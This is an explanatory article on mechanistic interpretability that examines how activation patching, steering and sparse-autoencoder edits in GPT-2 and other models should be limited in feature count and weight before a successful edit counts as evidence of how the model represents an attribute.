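# Measuring how minimal an activation edit must be to count as understanding

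## Activation edits and what researchers conclude from them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network computes internally. Most of the work concerns language models, programs that take in a text and predict how it continues. In one of the field's main experimental methods, researchers run a model on a sentence, change some of the numbers it has computed partway through, let the computation finish, and see how the prediction changes. The change they make to the numbers is called an edit. If the prediction changes as the researchers expected, they often conclude that they have found how the model represents something, such as a person's name or whether a noun is plural. The strength of that conclusion depends a great deal on how much the edit changed.

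### What there is to edit

An English speaker would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and so would a decent language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made sentences like this a standard test case by tracing how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, completes them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes each sentence by three attributes, which are properties of the input that a researcher might want to change in the model's internal state. The attributes are the indirect object's name (Mary), the subject's name (John), and the order in which the two names first appear.

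The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then refines these vectors layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

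$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ computes)}$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. This is how any information about "Mary", the second word, can reach the final word "to", where the model has to predict a name.

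The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single activation at "to" may encode that the text is English, that a name should come next, which names have appeared, and which of them appeared twice. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So if the activation represents the name "Mary", it probably does so with a direction, or a subspace spanned by a few directions, rather than a single coordinate.

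At the last layer the model multiplies the activation at the final token by a matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. For the example sentence the natural thing to measure is the logit difference:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} = \log \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

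A logit difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John". The measure detects partial effects that don't change the top answer, but it doesn't detect anything that raises both names' logits equally.

### Three ways to edit

Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on a different sentence, called the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on the donor and saves its activations. They then run the model on the original sentence, replace the chosen activation with the saved one, let the later layers compute as usual, and read the logits. They usually repeat this across many layers and positions.

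The choice of donor decides what the experiment can detect, since a patch carries over only what differs between the two sentences.

| Donor sentence | What differs from the original | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a book to | the indirect object's name | Alice |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to | the order of the names | Mary |
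| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to | all three attributes | John |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a book to | every name, and no name repeats | none in particular |

None of these donors would reveal the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next, because all of the sentences need a name there.

Researchers often report the result of a patch as a fraction of the distance between the two unedited runs:

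$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{original}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the original and −3 on the third donor in the table. A patched run at −3 then scores 1, and a patched run at 0 scores one half. But an edit that wrecks the computation, so that the model no longer favours either name, also lands at 0 and scores one half. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise checking the individual logits as well.

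Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation and needs no donor sentence at the time of the edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a typical recipe: average the activations over examples of one kind, subtract the average over examples of another kind, scale the result to length one, and add a multiple of it to the residual stream,

$$a' = a + \alpha v.$$

A researcher could steer the example sentence towards "Alice" by setting $v$ to the average activation at "to" over sentences whose answer is Alice, minus the average over sentences with other answers. The researcher also picks the strength $\alpha$, which the method itself does not limit.

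A feature dictionary permits finer edits. It is a set of vectors, called features, whose weighted sums approximate the model's activations. The usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that receives activations without any labels. In the notation of Makelov and colleagues, an encoder first computes a coefficient for every feature from the activation $a$:

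$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. A decoder then adds up the feature vectors $u_j$, each multiplied by its coefficient:

$$\hat a = \sum_j f_j u_j + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat a$ close to $a$ while penalizing the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so only a few features are active on any given input. There are typically many more features than dimensions.

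To edit through the dictionary, a researcher picks a set $S$ of features and moves their coefficients to new values $f_j^*$:

$$a' = a + \sum_{j \in S} (f_j^* - f_j)\, u_j$$

Setting $f_j^*$ to zero removes a feature, and setting it to the value from a donor sentence inserts one. Both edits leave unchanged whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ideally, an edit would only need to swap a feature for "the indirect object is Mary" with one for "the indirect object is Alice", but training does not guarantee that the SAE learns such features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer the word "latents" for what an SAE learns, because it is an open question whether the learned vectors match the network's own features.

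### The usual inference

The reasoning from a successful edit tends to run like this, with the name of the indirect object as the attribute:

1. The edit changes one part of the activation (a direction, a subspace, a few features) from a value that goes with "Mary" to a value that goes with "Alice".
2. If that part represents the indirect object's name, the model should now answer "Alice".
3. The model does answer "Alice".
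4. So that part of the activation represents the indirect object's name.

Introductions to activation patching often present edits as evidence of how a model works. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a patching tool for beginners, describes edits as showing what the model uses, whereas merely reading an activation shows what it represents. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), a patch that restores the right answer suggests that the activation "encodes information critical for the task". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says patching allows "definitive causal claims".

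The strong version is right that the edit caused the change, since the researcher changed something and the output changed. But the fourth step makes a claim about the edited part rather than the edit. That step is logically invalid because the third premise could be true for other reasons. The output can still be good evidence for the claim, but only to the extent that "Alice" would have been an unlikely answer if the edited part did *not* represent the name.

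### Replacing everything

The largest possible patch replaces the whole activation at "to", after the last layer, with the one from "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The next-token logits depend only on this activation, so the patched run gives exactly the donor's output, "Alice". This would happen in any transformer, regardless of how it stores names. The third premise was therefore certain in advance, and its truth is no evidence about how the activation is organized.

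Full replacement at a middle layer has a less certain outcome, because later layers can still draw information from the earlier words of the original sentence. If the replacement changes the answer to "Alice", then information that distinguishes the two sentences has reached that position by that layer. This result locates the information, but it doesn't show whether the name is encoded in one direction or spread across all of them, or whether one could change it without altering the subject's name.

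Full replacement can also come in disguise. Take as many random perpendicular vectors as the activation has dimensions, and treat them as a feature dictionary. Any activation is a weighted sum of them. If the researcher now moves all the weights from their values on the original sentence, $a_s$, to their values on the donor, $a_t$, the result is the donor's activation to the last decimal:

$$a_s + \sum_j \langle a_t - a_s,\, u_j\rangle\, u_j = a_t$$

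A dictionary of meaningless features has passed the activation-editing test. Makelov and colleagues argue more generally that editing is trivial if activations are dense sums of random features and the edit changes many of them. It is equally trivial if the edit replaces the whole activation with the target.

Limiting the number of changed features does not fix this by itself. If the dictionary contains only the vector $a_t - a_s$, the difference between the two activations, adding it once counts as changing one feature but is still a full replacement. Steering has a similar problem. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly constant length before each layer uses it. When $\alpha$ is large enough, $a + \alpha v$ points almost exactly along $v$ regardless of $a$, so the later layers receive almost none of the original activation, even though the edit is one-dimensional.

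### Three conclusions

Part of the confusion comes from the word "represents", which covers at least three claims of different strength.

The first conclusion is that researchers can control the behaviour, in this case by making an edit that causes the model to say "Alice". Every successful edit, including full replacement, supports this conclusion, at least for the sentences tested. Control is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants a model to stop producing insults may not care how it stores them.

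The second claim is that the attribute is separable from the others, so one can change the indirect object's name in an activation without changing the subject's name or the word order. Replacing the full activation doesn't test this, even when it produces the expected output. With the donor above, the subject is still John after the patch, but only because the donor's subject was also John. If the activation instead comes from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a book to", the patch transfers the subject's information along with the object's.

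The strongest of the three conclusions is that the model itself uses the edited part when it completes ordinary sentences. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a philosophical criterion, proposed by Harding in 2023, that makes such use part of what "representation" means. Under this criterion, an activation represents a property only if the system uses the information the activation carries about that property to perform its task.

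An edit can show that changing an activation affects a behaviour without showing that the activation is the mechanism behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusing harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism. Being able to change a feature separately also doesn't show that the model uses the edited direction. For example, a direction might barely vary on ordinary text even though later layers respond to it. Pushing on it could cleanly flip "Mary" to "Alice" through a hidden pathway, a route to the output that the model never takes on its own.

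Redundancy also complicates tests of whether a model uses a component. Suppose two components each carry the name and either one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an OR gate. Corrupting one component leaves the answer intact because the other still supplies the name, although the model uses both. If both are necessary, restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against use, and breaking a good run tests something different from repairing a bad one. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, accordingly distinguish a feature's sufficiency for a behaviour from the model's use of it.

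Even a faithful measurement at one place leaves rival mechanisms standing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show this with two components, the first feeding the second. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$, and suppose that $b = ma + c$ whenever the second is left to compute normally. Patching the first keeps the pair on that line. Patching the second leaves the first at its original value $a_0$. Now take any account of how the two produce the logit difference, and add to it the term

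$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c).$$

The term is zero in every state that either experiment produces. Both accounts fit the data from patching one component at a time, but their predictions differ when both components change together.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) frame the general complaint as two questions: what changed when researchers intervened, and why that change identifies this mechanism and no other. Answering the second question requires assumptions, including that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel route. Che and Li give a concrete reason to worry about this assumption, which is that steering can push a feature far outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs.

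Researchers therefore need to find which limits on an edit make its success evidence that an attribute is separable, or that the model uses the edited part. A cap on the number of changed features rules out the random dictionary, and a cap on the size of the change rules out the single difference vector. Makelov and colleagues' sparse controllability test considers both quantities. Neither cap obviously rules out a small push along a direction that the model does not use on ordinary text, so showing that the model uses the edited part may require a different kind of limit.

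## A test that limits both the number and the weight of edited features

Makelov and colleagues released their sparse controllability test in May 2024 and published a revised version, with much better results for SAEs, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The test measures how well a researcher can use a feature dictionary to change one attribute of a sentence, such as the indirect object's name, while changing few features and keeping most of the activation. It limits both the number of features changed and how much of the activation they account for, to rule out trivial successes from using a random dictionary or replacing the whole activation.

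The test needs both limits. An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of the three attributes, so that a single feature stands for "the indirect object is Mary, the subject is John, and Mary comes first". The 216 names in the dataset give about 93,000 combinations. Makelov and colleagues point out that such an SAE could represent every sentence almost perfectly with one active feature. A researcher could then change the name by removing one feature and adding another, which would replace everything the SAE had represented. Only a limit on weight rules out this edit, because it changes just two features.

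If a dictionary consists of random vectors and several hundred are active at once, there are so many subsets to choose from that one of them will add up to nearly any modest change in the activation. A researcher could then make a small, successful edit even though no vector in the dictionary has anything to do with names, and only a limit on the number of edited features rules that out.

### Choosing the features

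An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. At each token position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at this and earlier positions. The comparison determines how much of each position's value goes into the sum that forms the head's output. Makelov and colleagues edit these vectors, which are 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small, instead of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads that matter for the name sentences. Roughly, some detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

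Each edit covers a whole group of heads with the same role, because editing a single head often has too little effect to change the predicted word. The researchers compute all the edited activations beforehand and insert them in one run. When they edited the heads one after another, the early edits altered the later activations, and making the same change again could push those activations outside their usual range.

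At each site the procedure starts from two activations, $a_s$ from the original sentence and $a_t$ from a donor that differs from it only in the attribute to change. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of SAE features active on the original and the donor, with strengths $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. The task is to find a set $R$ of features to remove and a set $A$ of features to add, at most $k$ in total, that bring the edited activation as close as possible to the donor's:

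$$\min_{R \subset S,\; A \subset T,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \left\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \right\|_2$$

Added features keep the strength they had in the donor, so a researcher can't turn one up until it dominates everything else.

Finding the best edit is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Even when all the features point in the same direction and none are active in the donor, the problem amounts to picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. With 25 features active in each sentence and $k = 6$, there are about 18 million possible edits for every sentence at every site. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best single change first, then the best change given that one, and so on. This search can miss good combinations,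 so a dictionary may permit better edits than the test finds.

The search minimizes distance and doesn't use the model's output. Makelov and colleagues call this objective a heuristic and mention the alternative of matching the logit difference that full replacement produces. That would probably yield more successful edits, but it might also weaken the evidence, because the search could then select features that produce the right word through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

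The search also runs separately for every sentence, so it may delete "Mary" by removing one feature in one sentence and a different feature in the next. Makelov and colleagues allow this because an SAE could divide up the names sensibly without having one feature per name. For example, each feature could cover a pair of names, with every name belonging to two pairs. But this means a successful edit doesn't identify a single feature for "Mary", so they also run a stricter variant that ranks features by how closely their activity matches an attribute value across many sentences, and edits them in that order.

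### Weighing what an edit removes

The test measures the size of an edit by how much of the reconstructed activation it removes. Each active feature has a weight:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i u_i)^\top (\hat a - b_{dec})}{\left\| \hat a - b_{dec} \right\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is large when the feature's contribution is long and points the same way as the whole reconstruction. The contributions add up to $\hat a - b_{dec}$, so the weights add up to 1. The size of an edit is the total weight of the features in $R$.

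Suppose three perpendicular features are active, with strengths 3, 2 and 1. The squared length of their sum is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so their weights are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Removing the strongest feature removes nine times as much weight as removing the weakest, although each counts as one feature. A feature that points against the rest can have a negative weight. In the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the name sentences, 31% of weights were negative, but these averaged −0.002, so the weights behave much like shares of a total.

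Even an ideal edit has to remove some of a head's output, and if the name accounts for most of that output, an edit that changes the name has to remove most of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda make this point in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), a follow-up post on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the name sentences. They compare the weight an edit removes with the weight of the feature that a good hand-made dictionary would remove for the same change.

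The measure ignores what an edit adds, so an edit that removed nothing and added six strong features would have a size of zero. The post reports, however, that the added weight was on average about the same scale as the removed weight. The measure is also relative to the SAE's reconstruction. If the SAE reconstructs an activation badly, an edit can remove a weight of 1 and leave much of the original activation in place. A plain distance between the activation before and after the edit would reveal both problems.

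### What counts as success

The test compares two runs of the model, one with the edited activations inserted and one with the donor's complete activations inserted at the same heads. The edit's success is the fraction of test sentences on which both runs predict the same next token. This is fairer than counting how often the model predicts "Alice", because at some heads even full replacement wouldn't produce "Alice". For instance, changing the word-order information in the heads that pass on the "ignore this name" signal mostly disrupts the model's predictions and makes it more likely to answer with the subject.

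This measure can't detect overwriting, because an edit that amounts to full replacement gets a perfect score. Agreement can also be high when an edit does nothing, if full replacement at those heads rarely changes the predicted word. This often happened with the subject's name, so little can be learned from the results for that attribute.

To find out what a good dictionary could achieve, Makelov and colleagues built one from labelled sentences. Its feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

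$$u_{IO=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid IO = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The overall average plus one feature for each attribute then approximates any activation, and an edit swaps a single feature for another:

$$a' = a - u_{IO=\text{Mary}} + u_{IO=\text{Alice}}$$

These supervised edits agreed with full replacement on more than 80% of the sentences at every group of heads. In the revised version, Makelov and colleagues also checked the other attributes by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from an activation, and applying them after each edit. The probes' predictions generally matched the new value for the edited attribute and the old values for the other two. This is decent evidence that the attributes are separable in these activations, so an SAE could in principle do equally well.

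The supervised dictionary's quality depends on its labels. When the researchers labelled each sentence by its first, second and third name instead, the resulting features no longer approximated the model's behaviour well.

### The first results and the random baseline

The SAEs in the May 2024 experiments performed much worse than the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues trained one set on the name sentences and allowed edits to change 2, 4 or 6 features. These edits could change the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object's name, but they had to change more features than the supervised edits. The most successful ones also removed more weight than the supervised edits, though they didn't overwrite the SAE's features entirely.

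A second set of SAEs, trained on a large collection of general web text, did much worse. Edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 were not enough. The weight the edits removed often approached 1. Most of these SAEs had between 2 and 12 features active at a time on web text. If the numbers are similar on the name sentences, a limit of 32 does not constrain the search, which can remove every active feature and add every feature of the donor.

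Even an edit with this much freedom can fail, because it can only insert what the SAE reconstructs, and these SAEs reconstructed the relevant activations poorly. When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAEs' unedited reconstructions, the model already did notably worse on the name sentences than with the SAEs trained on those sentences. A low score on the test can therefore mean that an SAE failed to capture the name at all, rather than that it mixed the name with other attributes.

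Makelov and colleagues also checked whether a sparse dictionary of arbitrary directions could match the modest success of the SAEs trained on name sentences. They trained further SAEs on the same sentences but froze the feature vectors at their random starting values. Training could still adjust which features became active and how strongly, but the SAEs had to build every activation from a few random vectors. Edits with these SAEs were much less successful than edits with the ordinary ones. So the ordinary SAEs succeeded because of the directions they had learned, and the test can distinguish learned directions from random ones.

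The frozen SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. The web-text SAEs' successes are therefore weak evidence, because random directions would have produced similar ones. The features learned from web text may still be meaningful, since many of them were active on a recognisable set of name sentences, such as those with a particular indirect object. The comparison was also uneven, because the frozen SAEs had trained on the name sentences and the web-text SAEs had not. Frozen SAEs trained on web text would have been a closer match.

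### Better SAEs

The first experiments understated the performance of SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a workshop paper, describes these experiments as mostly exploratory and says they did not try to get the best performance from each SAE. For the follow-up post, Makelov improved the training and chose, for each site, the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint that produced edits closest to the donor's activation. He also tried gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. When only two features were changed, edits with gated SAEs came close to the supervised edits but removed more weight.

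Top-K SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and keep only the $K$ most active features, did better still in most cases. Makelov set $K$ to 3 to match the three features the supervised dictionary uses per activation. Makelov and colleagues found the same ranking in the ICLR version. At $k = 2$, ordinary SAEs were markedly worse than supervised dictionaries, while gated and especially top-K SAEs were competitive. Allowing more features improved the ordinary SAEs only slightly. SAEs with frozen random vectors still did much worse.

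Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the SAEs. They selected the gated SAEs because their edits were close to the donor, which is also what the search tries to achieve. This explains less of the top-K result, because for those SAEs they fixed $K$ in advance and used only the final training checkpoint.

A limit on the number of edited features also favours sparser SAEs, whether or not their features separate the attributes better, because each active feature has more weight on average. With three active features, the average weight is one third, so swapping one changes a large part of the activation, whereas with 25 the average is 0.04. The follow-up post compared 56 training snapshots at each site and found that sparser SAEs tended to produce edits closer to the donor. Sparsity predicted this better than the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the fraction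 of the logit difference that survives when the SAE's output replaces the activation. The weight of the edited features helps to tell whether a successful two-feature edit was also a small one.

Researchers can't rely on standard training metrics to judge how well an SAE separates attributes. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, separated attributes well despite scoring worse on those metrics.

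### Other tasks and larger models

The ICLR version also includes two smaller experiments on other tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", where a sensible answer is a later year. Makelov and colleagues edited the starting year at seven heads, using SAEs trained on such sentences. Changing two features matched full replacement 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit.

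The other experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Its prompts describe a child who loves an animal and a sport and end with "really loved both", so the model could continue with either. Makelov and colleagues edited one of the two and measured, for example, how often the new animal had a higher logit than the five other animals in the dataset. Full replacement achieved this 77% of the time. The supervised edit achieved it 73% of the time and barely affected the sport. This time they used top-K SAEs trained on the same stories as the model, not on the task's prompts. Edits that changed 2 to 8 features also barely affected the other attribute, but they were less effective than the supervised edit. So the success of top-K SAEs on the name sentences may depend on training them on those sentences, which isn't how researchers usually train SAEs.

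This approach takes a lot of work for each task. The name-sentence experiments relied on an existing map of the responsible heads and needed SAEs for about fifty sites. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reduced both requirements and applied the approach to new tasks on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters.

To find the sites automatically, they take pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute and estimate how much each connection between two parts of the model matters. If the connection carries $e_s$ on the original sentence and $e_t$ on the donor, the estimated effect of patching it is

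$$\Delta L \approx (e_t - e_s) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_s + g_t\right)$$

where $L$ is the logit difference or a similar measure, and $g_s$ and $g_t$ are its gradients with respect to the connection in the two runs. The gradients for every connection come from one backward pass per sentence, so the researchers don't need a separate patching run for each. They keep the connections with the largest average effects and put those that raise $L$ in a different group from those that lower it.

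Venhoff and colleagues also apply a handful of residual-stream SAEs to the outputs of many heads instead of training an SAE for every head. Every head writes to the residual stream, so an SAE that reconstructs the stream well should have learned the important directions in which the heads write. They also change the supervised dictionary by fitting a coefficient for each feature on each sentence, because attributes other than the presence of a name can be present to a degree.

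The less demanding procedure uses a linear approximation for $\Delta L$, which can be inaccurate for connections whose effect isn't close to linear. A person also still has to choose the attributes and write sentences that vary them one at a time.

### Combining success, count and weight

The test produces three numbers for each edit, which researchers can combine in different ways. Suppose edits with dictionary A succeed 70% of the time, change two features and remove a weight of 0.3, while edits with dictionary B succeed 90% of the time, change six features and remove a weight of 0.8.

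The simplest method is to set fixed limits and compare success within them. If edits may change at most two features and remove a weight of at most 0.5, A wins because B doesn't qualify. If the limits are six features and a weight of 0.8, B wins. Fixed limits are easy to understand and hard to game, but under a limit of 0.5, an edit that removes a weight of 0.51 fails while one that removes 0.49 isn't penalized.

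Makelov and colleagues instead plot a trade-off curve. In the first version they draw the success of an edit against the weight it removes, with points for 2, 4 and 6 features joined into a line. They rescale both axes so that the supervised edit serves as a reference:

$$\text{relative success} = \frac{s - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{sup}} - s_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{relative weight} = \frac{w - w_{\text{sup}}}{1 - w_{\text{sup}}}$$

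Here $s_{\text{none}}$ is the agreement with no edit, and $s_{\text{sup}}$ and $w_{\text{sup}}$ are the agreement and weight for the supervised edit. A relative success of 1 and a relative weight of 0 mean that the SAE has matched the supervised dictionary. Relative success is unreliable when $s_{\text{sup}}$ is close to $s_{\text{none}}$, as with the subject's name, because small errors in either value then change the result a great deal.

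A curve shows the whole trade-off, but it only ranks two dictionaries if one of them is at least as good everywhere. A and B each win on something, so the plot would leave the choice open. A single penalised score always gives an answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{success} - 0.02\,k - \mu \cdot \text{weight}$$

| Dictionary | Success | $k$ | Weight | Score at $\mu = 0.1$ | Score at $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
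| A | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.9 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

B wins at $\mu = 0.1$, A wins at $\mu = 0.5$, and they tie at $\mu = 0.24$. The test gives no way to determine which value of $\mu$ is right. The penalty of 0.02 per feature is equally arbitrary, and if it were 0.05 or more, B could not win at any positive $\mu$. The number of edited features also depends on the basis in which the researcher writes the activation.

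A score of this kind can also keep a reasonable option from ever ranking first. Suppose dictionary C has a success rate of 0.78, changes four features and removes a weight of 0.55. It succeeds more often than A, and its edits are smaller than B's, so someone might well prefer it to both. But its count and weight are halfway between theirs, and its success rate is 0.02 below their average of 0.8. Its score is therefore always 0.02 below the average of their scores, so at least one of them scores higher whatever the penalties are.

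Penalising only the weight removed beyond what the supervised edit removes avoids the need to choose $\mu$ in some cases but not others. If the supervised edit removes 0.8, neither dictionary is penalised for weight, and B wins at every $\mu$. But if the supervised edit removes 0.3, B has an excess of 0.5 and A has none, and the two tie at $\mu = 0.24$ again.

The choice of $\mu$ depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. At $\mu = 0.5$, removing another tenth of the reconstruction is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than five percentage points. Someone who only wants to control the model has little reason to penalize the amount removed, and could set $\mu$ close to zero. B's edits are weak evidence that the name is separable from the other attributes, even at 90% success, unless the name makes up most of the activation.

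## Counting what an edit changes

The penalised score above applied a penalty of 0.02 for every edited feature, which is reasonable only if a feature is a suitable unit to count. Researchers also count neurons, attention heads, dimensions, layers and tokens. The edit count is the number of units an edit changes, and the same edit can change few units of one kind and many of another.

| Unit | What one unit is | What changing one unit can alter |
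|---|---|---|
| dictionary feature | one coefficient in the weighted sum | every number in the activation, but only along one line |
| subspace dimension | one of the perpendicular directions that span the patched subspace | the same |
| neuron | one number in a vector that the network computes | that number |
| attention head | the whole output of one head at one token | 64 numbers in GPT-2 small |
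| layer | the residual stream at one layer | 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small |
| token | the edited activations at one position | 768 numbers per edited layer |

If a researcher changes the same five features at each token of a twelve-token sentence, the edit changes sixty coefficients, because each feature has one coefficient per token. It is correct to report the size of this edit as either five features or sixty coefficients.

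### The same edit in two bases

Take an activation with four numbers and add $(1,1,1,1)/2$ to it. This moves the activation along a single direction, so it is a one-feature edit for anyone whose dictionary contains that vector. It also changes four neurons. The reverse happens too. Adding $(1,0,0,0)$ changes one neuron, but in the dictionary

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

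it takes half of each vector, so it changes all four features.

One basis is sometimes easier to justify than others. Rotating the residual stream together with its weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a count of single coordinates there is partly an accident of training. Counting neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer is easier to justify, because the network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately and a rotation would change what it computes. Counts of heads, layers and tokens don't depend on the basis, but they are coarse.

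### Splitting and hoarding

Even when the unit is fixed, the choice of dictionary can distort the count. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for plural subjects, while another SAE trained on the same model has separate features for plural animals, plural people, plural tools and so on. Making the subject singular across a varied set of sentences means editing one feature with the first SAE and dozens with the second, although the model and the change to its activations are the same.

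In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons and SAE features in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations and together cover all of them. When they trained a dictionary whose units are blocks of several directions, one block covered every orientation. An edit that turned a curve by ninety degrees would have to swap several SAE features but could change only that one block.

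A dictionary can also make the count too low. Adding the single difference vector $a_t - a_s$ turned one full replacement into a one-feature edit. A dictionary containing the difference between every pair of activations would do the same for every edit, so $k$ would always be 1. For the 93,000 attribute combinations of the name sentences, that dictionary would need about 8.6 billion vectors.

### Charging for the choice in bits

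One remedy is to charge for how hard it is to specify which features the edit changes. Picking $k$ features out of $m$ takes

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k}$$

bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the set. Two features out of 16,000 cost about 27 bits and six out of 1,000 cost about 50. One vector out of 8.6 billion costs 33 bits, so the dictionary of differences no longer beats an honest two-feature edit. It does still beat the six-feature edit, because the charge grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. To rule it out properly one also has to charge for the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 8.6 billion vectors of 64 numbers take nearly four trillion bits to write down.

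Counting the bits needed to specify which features were edited does not help with splitting. Specifying one feature out of 16,000 takes 14 bits and specifying ten takes 118, so an attribute split across ten features looks about as bad in bits as it did in features.

Researchers have worked out this kind of accounting for SAEs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts: the strengths of the active features for every activation, and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The decoder adds little to the total for a large dataset, because one sends it only once. If $L_0$ of the dictionary's $D$ features are active, each with a strength that takes $B$ bits, the first part needs at most about

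$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per activation. For a public SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers directly. At the other extreme they consider a dictionary with one vector for every possible 128-token text, a close relative of the dictionary of differences. They put its cost at 13,993 bits. That figure seems to come from multiplying 7 by $\log_2 D$ where the formula adds them; the formula gives about 2,006. The SAE still wins, though by much less, and its message is also lossy, since it explains 93% of the variance.

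Ayonrinde and colleagues also show that counting active features can lead to choosing the wrong dictionary. Suppose two independent properties are each present half the time. A dictionary with one feature for each has 1 active feature on average. A dictionary with separate features for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" has 0.75, so it looks sparser. But if each feature is coded separately, the two-feature dictionary needs 2 bits per activation and the three-feature dictionary needs 2.43. If the properties instead nearly always occur together, with both present 45% of the time and each alone 5% of the time, the two-feature dictionary still needs 2 bits but the three-feature dictionary needs only 1.57, so a combined feature is worth having.

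Blocks deal with splitting more directly, because a researcher can name a group of directions once. Fel and colleagues give the total cost of describing an activation as

$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k} + L(\text{code}) + L(\text{residual}) + \tfrac{1}{N} L(\text{dictionary}),$$

where $k$ of $G$ blocks are active, the residual is what the blocks fail to reconstruct, and the $N$ tokens share the cost of the dictionary. With 32,768 directions in blocks of four, choosing two blocks costs 25 bits, whereas choosing the same eight directions one at a time costs 105. The coordinates inside the blocks still cost something, so bigger blocks are not free. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity the researchers compared.

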